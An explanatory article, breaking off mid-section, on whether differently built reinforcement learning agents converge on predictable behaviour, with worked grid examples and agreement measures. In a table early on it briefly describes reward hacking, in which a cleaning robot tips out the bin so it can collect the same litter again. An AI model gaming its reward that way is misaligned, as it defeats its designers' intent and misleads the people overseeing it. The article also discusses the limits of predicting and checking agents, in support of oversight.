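# The Rational Agent Hypothesis: do differently built reinforcement learning agents end up behaving alike, and can an observer predict them?

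## What the hypothesis claims

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers, trading software, and language models that carry out tasks. The Rational Agent Hypothesis is the conjecture that agents trained well on the same task end up showing the same class of behaviours whatever their internal design, and that an outside observer, such as a large language model, can therefore predict their actions from a description of the task.

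"The Rational Agent Hypothesis" is a label, not an established term, for three claims that are easy to confuse but can be false independently of one another. Two established terms sound similar. The "reward hypothesis", set out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), holds that whatever we mean by a goal can be written as maximising a sum of rewards. It does not cover how trained agents behave. The convergent rationality thesis, the subject of *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, concerns whether capable systems become goal-directed even when their designers try to limit them.

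### States, actions, rewards and policies

MountainCar is a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to back up the left slope first to gain momentum. The agent isn't told this and has to learn it by trial and error. At each step it receives the *state* (the car's position and velocity), picks one of three *actions* (push left, push right or coast) and gets back a number, the *reward*. In the usual version the reward is minus one for every step until the car reaches the flag, so the only way to score better is to arrive sooner. One attempt is called an *episode*.

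What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, an agent that collects a single reward of 1 after 15 steps has a return of about 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps gets 0.84. A two-step detour therefore lowers the return by about two per cent, and whether an agent that makes it still counts as "trained well" depends on how large a shortfall one allows.

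A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to pick an action in each state. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return of any policy, and a task may have many of them. The *near-optimal class* contains every policy whose expected return is within a stated margin of the highest. Training adjusts the policy gradually. A *run* is one independent training with its own random seed. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the random events during training, so two runs of identical code can produce different policies.

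Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, prefers the word "policy" because "agent" implies planning and goals that nobody has yet shown to be there. A commenter on the post agrees but thinks Turner takes the point too far, and defines an agent purely by its behaviour, as something that effectively pursues a goal in a large variety of unfamiliar environments. A policy trained in one environment may well fail that test. "Rational agent" implies still more. Sotala, Alex_Altair and Bloom use it to mean an entity that has a utility function, forms beliefs, evaluates the consequences of its possible actions and takes the one that maximises its utility. The hypothesis concerns only outward behaviour, so it requires none of this, and a lookup table with the right action written next to each state would satisfy it.

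### What "differently built" covers

An agent's *design* is its network architecture, learning algorithm and planning method. *Reinforcement Learning* sorts the algorithms mainly by what they learn. Q-learning, a value-based method, estimates the return the agent would get from taking each action in each state and then acting as well as possible. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-based methods such as REINFORCE and PPO adjust the action probabilities directly, raising those of actions that turned out well. Model-based methods learn to predict the next state and the reward, and use the predictions to plan ahead. Algorithms also differ in the data they can use. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's actions, while off-policy methods can learn from any actions, including human demonstrations.

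Why would anyone expect such different procedures to end in the same place? The best reason is Bellman's equation, which the optimal action values Q* must satisfy:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state comes next. The right-hand side contains the task's rewards, its transitions and the discount factor γ, but nothing about networks or algorithms. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so every method that solves it exactly arrives at the same values.

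Most interesting tasks have too many states for an exact solution, so the guarantee no longer holds. According to the survey, Q-learning may diverge when a neural network replaces the table of values. Policy-gradient methods are proven to converge for many common policy classes, but not all, and only to a local optimum. Two agents with different designs can therefore end up with different policies for reasons unrelated to the task.

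Even agents with identical values can behave differently if they use different rules to turn values into actions. If an agent values two actions at 4 and 6, an ε-greedy rule that acts at random a tenth of the time chooses the better action with probability 0.95. A Boltzmann rule, which weights actions by the exponential of their value divided by a *temperature*, chooses it with probability 0.88 at temperature 1. If the values are 4.9 and 5.1 instead, the ε-greedy probability stays at 0.95, while the Boltzmann probability drops to 0.55. An experimenter who compares two designs without matching these rules will measure a difference that comes from the rules rather than from what the agents learned.

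### Three claims

*Convergence* is the claim that training leads different designs to the same class of policies. The field already uses the word for a single agent settling down, as in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023). An agent can converge in that sense without reaching the same class of policies as other agents.

*Narrowness* is the claim that the class is small enough for its members to act alike. Without it, convergence is easy to show. Every competent MountainCar agent belongs to the class "all policies that reach the flag eventually", but an observer can infer little from that about what the car does at step 12. The phrase "trained well" can also make convergence true by definition. If it means "has a return within the margin", then every well-trained agent is in the near-optimal class, and the only open questions are whether a given design gets there at all and whether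 the designs that do land in the same part of it. Researchers therefore have to fix the margin before they look at the agents. Widening it afterwards makes convergence easier to find but narrowness harder to find.

*Predictability* is the claim that an observer can work out the class, and hence the actions, from the task description (the states, actions, rules and reward), without a *history*, which is a record of what the agent has done. If the observer had a history, a correct prediction would not show that the task alone fixes the behaviour, because the observer might have copied a pattern from the agent's past actions.

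The agreement between two agents sets an upper limit, but no lower limit, on how accurately an observer can predict them from the task description alone. Suppose two deterministic agents choose the same action in a share A of some set of states. An observer who has only the task description makes the same prediction for both, so the observer can be right about both where they agree but about at most one where they differ. Average accuracy over the pair therefore cannot exceed A + (1 − A)/2 = (1 + A)/2, which is 85% at 70% agreement. There is no lower limit because the observer may be wrong about both agents in every state even if they always agree.

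So there are four cases, and each has a simple example.

| | The observer predicts the actions | The observer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The agents act alike** | In MountainCar, well-trained agents back up the left slope for momentum and then drive right. An observer who knows some physics expects this. | A cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of litter it picks up. Every design learns to tip out the bin and collect the same litter again. The observer expects a clean floor. |
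| **The agents act differently** | On a path beside a cliff, an agent trained with the Sarsa algorithm keeps well back and a Q-learning agent walks along the edge. An observer who knows the algorithm gets both right. | Two corridors of equal length lead to the exit. Each run settles on one by an accident of its seed, and even the agent's design gives the observer no clue which. |

The litter case is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent maximises the reward as written but produces a result nobody wanted. The task description includes the reward rule, so a careful reader could have spotted the trick, but the observer based the prediction on the rule's purpose instead of its wording. If the flaw had been a simulator bug that the description left out, no reader, however clever, could have found it.

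In the textbook cliff example, Sarsa and Q-learning both take occasional random steps during training. Sarsa's estimates account for its own future random steps, so it learns to stay away from the edge. Q-learning's estimates assume the best action from the next step on, so it learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge. If the experimenter gradually reduces the random steps to nothing, the two can end up on the same path. Until then they behave differently, and an observer can predict them quite well, but only by knowing the algorithm as well as the task. This counts against the hypothesis as stated.

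Similarity between agents is easy to overstate. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared mice with two artificial agents in a task with a predator that is not always in view. One agent was trained by reinforcement learning. The other was a language model given an image of the scene and a text description of the task, with no hints about strategy. Both often behaved recklessly, and the language model lacked the adaptive caution of the mice. This similarity is suggestive because the two agents work so differently, but recklessness is a coarse description, and two reckless agents can take different routes. The language model also had no training on the task, so the result bears on whether unlike systems can behave alike, but hardly on whether training makes them do so.

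### The intentional stance

The idea behind predictability is much older than these agents. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considered how a human opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. One way is to trace the machine's physical state, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. Another is to follow the program step by step, but the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do that. The third is to work out the best move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the computer to play it. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is optimal.

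Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to predict something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further those goals in light of those beliefs. Reinforcement learning seems well suited to this method because the reward function specifies the goal, so the observer doesn't have to guess it.

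The recipe doesn't refer to what the system is made of, and Dennett considered this neutrality about "details of implementation" a strength. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* outlines his thought experiment about three characters. Mary is a person, Ruth copies Mary's design, and Sally has a different design but simulates Mary. All three are the same intentional system. But Dennett stipulates that Sally behaves like Mary, while the Rational Agent Hypothesis predicts that training will produce agents like Sally, which behave alike despite their different designs. This is an empirical prediction, so a thought experiment can't settle it.

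Dennett expected the stance to work when there is reason to think the design is good. He gave the example of a planet of unfamiliar creatures, and argued that if they evolved by natural selection, they will respond appropriately to at least some of the more common kinds of event in their environment. Training plausibly plays the role of selection for an artificial agent. If so, the restriction to common events also applies, and an observer has much less reason to expect good actions in states that rarely came up in training.

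He also acknowledged how the predictions can go wrong. The observer may be mistaken about the system's goals or information. The goals may not single out one best move. The system's design may have weaknesses. Or the observer may be worse than the system at finding the best move, which is a problem if a weaker system is meant to watch a stronger one.

In practice, observers sometimes attribute the wrong goal to an agent. In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and other language models of that time to predict an agent's moves in MountainCar from a task description and a short history. Near the end of an episode, the agent kept pushing right to finish, but the language models tended to suggest pushing left to avoid overshooting, which the task does not penalise. In Dennett's terms, they had attributed to the agent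 a desire it had no reason to have. The researchers suspect that pre-training biased the models towards caution, though they did not test this directly.

Whether a prediction succeeds also depends heavily on how exact it has to be. Dennett estimates that in a typical chess position, the stance narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen with any merit. An observer using it cannot predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but may be able to predict confidently that the trader will not buy utilities today. With the two corridors, the observer can be sure that the agent will take a shortest route, but has only an even chance of predicting whether it will go left. Unless a test fixes the level of detail in advance, its result could support or contradict the hypothesis.

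Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which one can describe as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. The prediction never fails, but it adds nothing to what everyone already knew. The same may be true of an observer who correctly predicts "push right" throughout the last stretch of MountainCar, since predicting "the same as the last step" would score as well. An observer's accuracy is only meaningful when compared with the accuracy of a simple rule like that.

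### Why the answer matters

Someone who oversees an agent would like to know what it is about to do. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of whether an agent will turn left in the next five seconds. The study used agents' inner states to make predictions, and found that the plans of agents that plan explicitly were more useful than other kinds of inner state. If the hypothesis held, an overseer could predict an agent's behavior from the task description alone. If it fails, how well an agent can be overseen may depend on how it is built, which would be a reason to prefer some designs over others.

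The hypothesis also matters in practice when companies replace one model with another, which they do often, usually because the new one scores at least as well. If the hypothesis is right, the results of safety tests on the old model would largely apply to the new one. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, expect the opposite for agents built on language models. They argue that two agents with the same end score can differ in how they use memory, tools and feedback along the way, and should then fail differently in deployment. They propose ways to measure these differences but have not run the experiment, so both predictions are still conjectures.

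If the hypothesis is true, one drawback is that differently built agents would also fail in the same ways. A second agent of a different design, brought in to check the first, would make the same mistakes.

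## Working out how many good policies a task allows

Agents that converge only to a class of policies can still differ as much as that class allows. For a small task, anyone can calculate how much they could differ before training a single agent. For a large task, the same calculation on a simplified version gives some idea of where agents are likely to behave differently.

### One value function, many policies

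The calculation treats the task as a *finite Markov decision process*, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, the reward r(s, a, s′) for that step, and a rule for where episodes start. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

Let V*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s. It satisfies the *Bellman optimality equation*, given earlier for actions and here for states:

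V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)]

The sum Σ averages the bracket over the possible next states, weighting each by its probability. The result is the action value Q*(s, a), and "max" picks the action with the highest value.

Only one value function can solve this equation. If two guesses at V* differ by at most d in any state, putting each through the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd, because the guesses enter only through the term that γ multiplies. Two solutions would both come out unchanged, so the largest difference between them could be no more than γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, that difference must be zero.

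The equation fixes the values but not the actions. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that a policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting point exactly when it uses only actions that reach the maximum. If two actions tie, the agent may always take the first, always take the second, or choose between them at random. Grand-Clément therefore considers it improper to speak of "the" optimal policy.

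### Six ways across a grid

One example is a 3-by-3 grid in which the agent starts in the top-left cell and the episode ends when it reaches the bottom-right one. It can move up, down, left or right. Every move has a reward of −1, including a move into a wall, which leaves the agent where it is. There is no discounting, so the shrinking argument doesn't apply, but counting back from the goal gives the values. V* for each cell is minus the fewest moves needed to reach the goal from that cell.

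The shortest routes take two moves right and two moves down, in any order, so there are six, each with a return of −4. In the four cells of the top-left block, "right" and "down" are equally good. In each of the other four non-goal cells, only one action is best. So there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies that are optimal from every cell, and infinitely many stochastic ones.

If only the return from the starting cell counts, the class is far larger. A policy then needs good actions only in the four cells along its route and can do anything in the other four. So 4⁴ = 256 deterministic policies follow each route, which makes 1,536 in all. An experimenter who compares returns from the usual start can't tell these policies apart, although some of them would make an agent that started in a different cell walk into a wall forever.

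Suppose two agents each pick one of the six routes with equal probability. Their routes match one time in six, and no observer can predict an agent's route more often than that. But an observer can predict with certainty that the agent will be at the goal after four moves and will never go up or left. Convergence is perfect in this case, but whether the class counts as narrow depends on what the observer has to predict.

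How much two policies agree also depends on the measure. Two policies drawn at random from the sixteen choose the same action in six of the eight cells on average (75%), but they follow the same route only about 19% of the time.

Two policies with the same return may do worse when mixed, even though mixing tied actions is harmless. Suppose agent A follows the top edge but would go up from the cell below the start, and agent B follows the left edge but would go left from the cell beside the start. Both have a return of −4, because neither visits the cell where it would make a mistake. A third agent that tosses a coin in every cell to choose between A's action and B's sometimes walks straight back to the start, so its average return is below −4. Grand-Clément proves the general point with a small task in which two perfect policies, mixed this way, fail half the time. Before averaging several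 trained agents into one, it is therefore worth checking that they agree in the states the others visit, as well as that they score equally.

### Costs that break ties

If entering the centre cell carries an extra penalty of 1, the return of the four routes that pass through it drops to −5, leaving the two edge routes as the best. If entering the top-right corner also carries a penalty of 0.10, the return of the route along the top drops to −4.10, and the only best route is down, down, right, right.

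| Task | Best routes | Deterministic policies optimal from every cell | Chance that two agents match, if each picks a best route at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grid | 6 | 16 | 1/6 |
| Extra cost on the centre | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Extra costs on the centre and one corner | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last row still has two policies because "right" and "down" tie in the centre cell. No optimal agent reaches that cell from the start cell, but agents may differ again if an experimenter places them there.

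A corner penalty of 0.001 instead of 0.10 would still have left a single optimal route. This is typical. For long-run average reward, *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) proves that in a broad class of tasks, an arbitrarily small change can make any one of several tied policies the only optimal one. Uniqueness alone therefore gives little reason to expect trained agents to agree, and the optimal policy's margin over the alternatives matters more.

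### How accurate agents have to be to agree

Trained agents act on estimates of the action values, and the errors in those estimates differ from agent to agent. In the starting cell of the grid with both costs, "down" is worth −4.00 and "right" is worth −4.10, so the action gap is 0.10. If every agent's estimates are off by less than 0.05, every agent values "down" above −4.05 and "right" below −4.05. They all go down, even if no two have the same estimates.

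The same argument works in general. If the gap in a state is g and every estimate is off by less than g/2, the estimate for the best action is above its true value minus g/2, and the estimates for all other actions are below that number. A greedy agent, which takes the action with the highest estimate, therefore picks the best action. If this holds in every state, all greedy policies are the same. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves this for tasks with a single optimal policy, using the smallest gap in any state.

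The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, an agent that overrates both actions by 3 still goes down. At an exact tie, no accuracy is high enough, because even the smallest error can determine which action the agent takes. In the grid with both penalties, the other cells on the best route have gaps of 1, so agents are most likely to choose different actions in the starting cell.

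The true action gap depends only on the task, but the gap an algorithm learns may also depend on the algorithm. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) describe an agent that can repeatedly eat cake or abstain. Eating earns a reward of 1 but leads half the time to a bad state with no way out. Abstaining is better by a small amount ε, so an estimate that is off by ε can make the agent always eat. They then changed the Bellman update to treat an action that leads back to the same state as if it were repeated. The optimal policy stays the same, but at a discount factor of 0.9 the gap grows from ε to about 1.8ε.

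The change affected how agents rode a simulated bicycle, which they had to balance and steer to a goal. With a coarse approximation of the values, the standard update at first produced policies that circled the goal forever, while the modified one quickly produced policies that rode to it. In theory, both updates have the same optimal policies. So two designs can behave differently on the same task because one tolerates more error, which counts against the idea that the task alone determines behavior.

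### Why equal scores can hide different behaviour

An agent that misjudges a close call loses little by it. Suppose its action values are off by at most e. If it prefers action b to the best action a, then b can't truly be more than 2e worse, because the agent can overrate b by at most e and underrate a by at most e. In the worst case it makes such a mistake at every step, and the discounted losses add up to

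2e + γ·2e + γ²·2e + … = 2e / (1 − γ)

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) states this bound and credits it to Singh and Yee (1994). With e = 0.05 and a discount of 0.9, the loss is at most 1.0, which is a tenth of the highest possible return of 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. At a discount of 0.99, the same error allows a loss of up to 10.

A similar bound, with the factor 2γ/(1 − γ), holds for agents that learn the values of states instead of actions. At a discount of 0.99 the factor is 198, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls pessimistic but finite. The cake example supports the description "pessimistic". At a discount of 0.9, errors just over half the gap are enough to make the agent always eat. The bound then allows a loss of about 10ε, but the agent loses about 1.8ε.

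In the grid with both penalties, an agent with errors of 0.06 may go right at the start and take the top route. Its return is then −4.10 instead of −4.00, a difference of 2.5%. But it differs from the other agent at every step, moving right, right, down, down instead of down, down, right, right.

In general, a small action gap makes an agent more likely to confuse the actions but keeps the resulting regret small, according to *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014). According to *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), the return suffers mainly when the gap is about as large as the error and neither is small. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent chooses the right action in states with a large gap, but almost no evidence of what it does in other states.

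The expected amount of disagreement then depends on how common near-ties are. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) describes their frequency with an exponent that is larger when small gaps are rarer. With a larger exponent, the error from wrong actions falls faster as the value estimates improve. The distribution of gaps over the states agents visit is therefore more useful for testing the hypothesis than the average gap, which a few obvious decisions can inflate.

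### What narrows or widens the class

*Discounting* breaks ties between policies that earn the same reward at different times. Suppose the grid has no penalty per move and gives a single reward of 1 at the goal. Without discounting, an agent that wanders for a hundred moves first does as well as one that goes straight there, and every policy that is certain to reach the goal is optimal. With a discount of 0.9, a four-move route is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and a six-move route 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so only the six shortest routes are optimal. No discount can separate those six, because they all reach the goal on the fourth move.

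Heavy discounting can also widen the class of near-optimal policies, because distant rewards then barely affect the return. If a choice now determines whether the agent gets 10 or 20 in fifty steps' time, the difference is worth about 6 at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 0.05 at 0.9. At 0.9, agents that choose differently will have almost the same return.

*Penalties on time or energy* narrow the class of good policies only if they differ between the tied options. A fixed energy penalty per move affects all six routes equally. A penalty of 0.1 for each change of direction leaves only the two edge routes, because they turn once and the others turn two or three times. The state then has to include the direction of the last move, because the reward depends on it.

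*Random transitions* can increase or reduce the number of good policies. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability p, and the other does so with probability 1 − p. The action gap shrinks as the outcomes become more random. At a discount of 0.9, the gap is 0.72 when p is 0.9, 0.09 when p is 0.55, and zero when p is 0.5.

Noise can also break ties between actions. Suppose that in the plain grid each move goes as intended 80% of the time and slips to either side 10% of the time each. In the cell to the right of the start, "right" and "down" tied without noise, but now "right" is worth about −3.889 and "down" about −3.903. Moving down risks a slip back to the start, while a slip when moving right either leaves the agent in place or takes it closer to the goal. The number of deterministic policies that are optimal from every cell falls from sixteen to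 four. But the gap is only 0.014, so the agreement condition requires errors below 0.007. The slips also make the agent's path harder to predict, even for an observer who knows its policy exactly.

*Hidden state* makes the class of good policies depend on the agent's design. Suppose the agent in the plain grid sees its row but not its column. Without memory, it has to follow the same rule in every cell of a row, so it can get −4 only by going down, down, right, right. An agent that can count its moves can still follow any of the six routes. An observer who knows only the rules of the grid would give the wrong odds for the agent without memory, so the task description has to include what the agent can see.

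A wide enough *margin* can undo the effect of everything else. In the grid with both penalties, a margin of 0.05 leaves one route, a margin of 0.10 also allows the top route, and a margin of 1 allows all six. An experimenter who accepts any agent within 5% of the best return allows a shortfall of 0.20 and should expect to see both edge routes.

### Reward shaping leaves the class alone

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, which is called *reward shaping*, but these rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a simulated bicycle from 1998 whose designers rewarded progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward over and over.

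*Potential-based* shaping prevents this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to every step the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses that reward when it leaves. Over a whole episode, the potentials of all the states between the first and the last cancel out. If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets this same constant, so their ranking can't change. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such shaping doesn't change the set of optimal policies.

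In the plain grid, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. Each move towards the goal then earns +1 from the shaping, which cancels the −1 for the move. All six routes now return 0 instead of −4, so they still tie. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. This kind of shaping therefore can't break a tie or change the size of an action gap, though it may help agents learn more accurate values.

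The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. If an episode can end in several places with different potentials, the leftover term differs between policies, and the shaping may favour one ending over another. Adding a constant to every reward can also change which policies are best, unless the task never ends. In the grid, adding 2 to every reward changes the reward for each move from -1 to 1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

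### An entropy bonus makes the optimum unique

Many algorithms give the agent a bonus for choosing actions randomly. The bonus is the temperature, a number that sets its size, times the *entropy* of the action probabilities. Entropy is zero when the agent always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove for a general version of this bonus that exactly one policy is optimal at each positive temperature. Intuitively, if two different policies were tied for best, a suitable blend of them would earn the same reward and a larger bonus, so neither could be optimal.

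The unique policy usually earns slightly less of the original reward than the best policy, because it sometimes takes worse actions to gain the bonus. In the plain grid at a temperature of 0.1, the agent still takes a shortest route more than 99.9% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, its policy approaches one that takes each of the six shortest routes with probability 1/6. From the cell to the right of the start, this limiting policy goes down with probability 2/3, because two of the three shortest routes from there begin that way.

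Jhaveri and colleagues propose a different method, in which the temperature used to estimate values falls faster than the one used to choose actions. With suitable settings, the agent ends up choosing each of the best actions in a state with equal probability. In the grid, it then takes each edge route with probability 1/4 and each route through the centre with probability 1/8. Both methods lead to policies that are optimal for the original reward, but to predict how likely each route is, an observer has to know which method the designer used.

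So the bonus narrows the class to a single policy but doesn't make the route predictable. The KL divergence between two agents that learn the first of these policies perfectly is zero, but they take the same route only one time in six. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) tune the temperature so that separate runs agree more closely in both their action probabilities and the actions they take.

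### A checklist to use before training

1. Write down what the agent can see and remember. If two situations look the same to it but call for different actions, work out the best policies separately for each design.
2. Fix what the observer has to predict (the outcome, the route or every action) and how far below the best return an agent may fall. Do both before looking at any agent.
3. Look for symmetry. If swapping two directions leaves the task unchanged, every optimal route has a mirror image that is also optimal. The plain grid has this symmetry, and the corner cost removes it.
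4. Solve the task, or a smaller version of it, by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. With a discount below 1, the values are accurate to within ε once an update changes none of them by more than ε(1 − γ).
5. List the action gap in every state that good policies visit. Mark the states where it is less than twice the error expected from a trained agent, and expect disagreement there.
6. Count the routes or outcomes within the margin, and calculate how often two agents that choose among them at random would match. Measured agreement should beat this figure before anyone credits it to more than chance.
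7. Separate potential-based shaping from other extra rewards. The first can be ignored when counting optimal policies, while the others belong to the task. If there is an entropy bonus, calculate the action probabilities it implies and the prediction ceiling that follows from them.
8. Repeat the count with a slightly different discount, noise level and margin. If the number of good routes jumps, a result from one setting says little about the next.
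9. Check whether other learning agents share the environment, since a game may have several equilibria and the best action then depends on which one the others play.

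## Measuring whether two agents behave alike

The calculations so far show how much good agents could differ on a task, but experimenters have to compare trained agents to find out how much they actually differ. Two agents can match perfectly on one measure and differ completely on another.

### Five measures, from loose to strict

Suppose two agents have learned the plain 3-by-3 grid described earlier. Wherever "right" and "down" are equally good, agent A goes right and agent B goes down. A therefore follows the top edge and then the right edge, while B follows the left edge and then the bottom one.

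The *difference in return* is |J₁ − J₂|, where J is an agent's average return over many episodes. For A and B it is zero, since both score −4. This measure is an initial check that shows whether both agents are in the near-optimal class, and so whether comparing them bears on the hypothesis.

*Event agreement* is the share of episodes in which a chosen event E happens to both agents or to neither:

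(1/N) Σᵢ 1[E₁(i) = E₂(i)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both agents start episode i in the same state. A and B always agree on the event "reaches the goal in four moves" and never agree on "passes through the top-right corner". Event agreement suits an overseer who cares about one particular outcome. The experimenter has to name the event in advance, because any two agents will agree on some events.

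*State overlap* compares where the agents spend their time. If p(s) is the share of its steps that an agent spends in state s, the overlap is

1 − ½ Σₛ |p₁(s) − p₂(s)|

A and B each act in four cells and have only the starting cell in common, so their overlap is 25%. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, use the half-sum as a distance, after dividing each dimension of the state into ten bins. A state with ten dimensions therefore needs ten billion bins. Binning also treats states in different bins as entirely different, however close they are, so two cars that are always a centimetre apart could have no overlap. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how far one would have to shift one agent's visits to turn them into the other's. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) applies it to visits to state-action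 pairs. State measures are useful when the route matters, or when two designs have different sets of actions that can't be compared directly.

*Action agreement* is the share of states in which both agents choose the same action:

(1/N) Σₛ 1[π₁(s) = π₂(s)]

A and B choose the same move in 50% of the states they visit, because they agree where only one move is good but differ where two tie. This rate limits an observer who has only the task description to 75% accuracy. *RevengeBench* (2026) scores actions with no natural order, such as directions in a game of Snake, as either the same or different. For quantities such as the size of a poker raise, it uses a graded distance, which distinguishes choosing the wrong amount from choosing the wrong move.

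*KL divergence* compares the probabilities of all the actions in a state:

D(π₁ ‖ π₂) = Σₐ π₁(a | s) · log[π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s)]

The experimenter then averages the KL divergence over states. The ε-greedy and Boltzmann agents described earlier, which both value two actions at 4.9 and 5.1, choose the better one with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55. They prefer the same action, but the divergence is 0.41 or 0.69, depending on which agent comes first. Hussing and colleagues average the two directions, which gives 0.55 here. For A and B the divergence is infinite, because each always takes an action that the other never takes. KL divergence is therefore only useful for agents that give every action some probability. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and is always finite. *Characterizing Policy Divergence for Personalized Meta-Reinforcement Learning*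 (2020) uses it for visits to state-action pairs.

Small divergences between two agents add up over an episode. The KL divergence between their whole trajectories is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the histories the first agent reaches. Even a divergence of 0.02 per step comes to 1 over fifty steps. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to compare agents built on language models.

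If two deterministic agents start in the same state and choose the same action in every state they reach, they also match on all the looser measures. When they agree on most actions but not all, a match on the looser measures is no longer guaranteed. Kanervisto and colleagues give the example of a doorway, where a single different action decides whether an agent ever sees the other half of the world, so two policies can agree in almost every state and still spend their time in different places. Agents can also choose different actions with the same result, as when two robots in a corner push against different walls and neither moves. One remedy, from *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (2022), is to compare the probabilities of the next state instead of the actions. A simpler one is to report a state measure and an action measure together.

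### Which states to compare

Action agreement and KL divergence are averages over states, so the result can depend heavily on which states are included. Suppose two agents take the same route across the grid, but training has left their actions random in the four cells off the route. They agree in all four cells on the route and, on average, in one of the other four. Their agreement is therefore 100% over the states they visit and 62.5% over the whole grid. The first figure better describes what they do from the usual start, but the second matters if something might push an agent off its route.

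Comparing two agents only in states that one of them reached can also mislead. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, compared two runs of the same algorithm on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole by moving left or right. In 5,000 states that run 29 reached, run 29 pushed left about half the time, but run 11 pushed left in 4,994 of them. In 5,000 states that run 11 reached, run 29 always pushed right. An experimenter with only one run's states would have concluded that the other run hardly reacts to the pole. The two runs had very different returns (500 and about 131), so the case illustrates the measure but doesn't test the hypothesis.

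Grouping states coarsely can make agents look more alike than they are. Liu also divided each of CartPole's four state variables into four bins and listed each run's usual action for the combinations of bins it had met often enough. The lists for runs 11 and 29 shared 77 combinations, and the usual action was the same for all of them. Yet in individual states the two runs agreed only 51% of the time. Liu suggests that the bins may have been too wide to capture the differences.

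When one agent is the reference, it is natural to compare the two on the states that agent visits. *RevengeBench*, which tests attempts to reconstruct a hidden policy, takes all its states from games the hidden policy played, so a reconstruction can't score well by steering into states where the right action is obvious. When neither agent is the reference, it is fairest to take an equal number of states from each.

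### Behavioural consistency

Hussing and colleagues combine a divergence with a choice of states in their definition of *behavioural consistency*. For a training algorithm 𝒜, it is

V(𝒜) = E[ Eₛ[ D(π₁(· | s), π₂(· | s)) ] ]

This is the expected divergence between two policies from independent runs of 𝒜. The outer average is over pairs of such policies, and the inner one is over the states that policies trained by 𝒜 visit. Despite the name, a lower value means more consistent behaviour, and zero means that every run produces the same action probabilities in those states.

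To estimate it, they trained ten runs, recorded 20 episodes of each, pooled the states and calculated the symmetric KL divergence for every pair of runs. They used these states instead of a fixed outside set because the states a policy visits are part of its behaviour; for example, a robot that hops passes through different positions from one that walks.

They warn that an algorithm can get a perfect score by always producing the same constant policy. For example, a car that always pushes right, however it was trained, has a V of zero but never gets out of the valley. Any report of consistency therefore also has to give the return.

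Randomness can also lower the KL divergence between two agents even when their average actions stay equally far apart. If both agents draw their actions from bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by 2σ², so doubling σ cuts it to a quarter. Hussing and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the agents' actions over 100 steps, to check that greater randomness did not explain the whole drop in KL divergence.

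### Agreement by chance and forced moves

Two agents that push right 92% of the time will agree in about 85% of states even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

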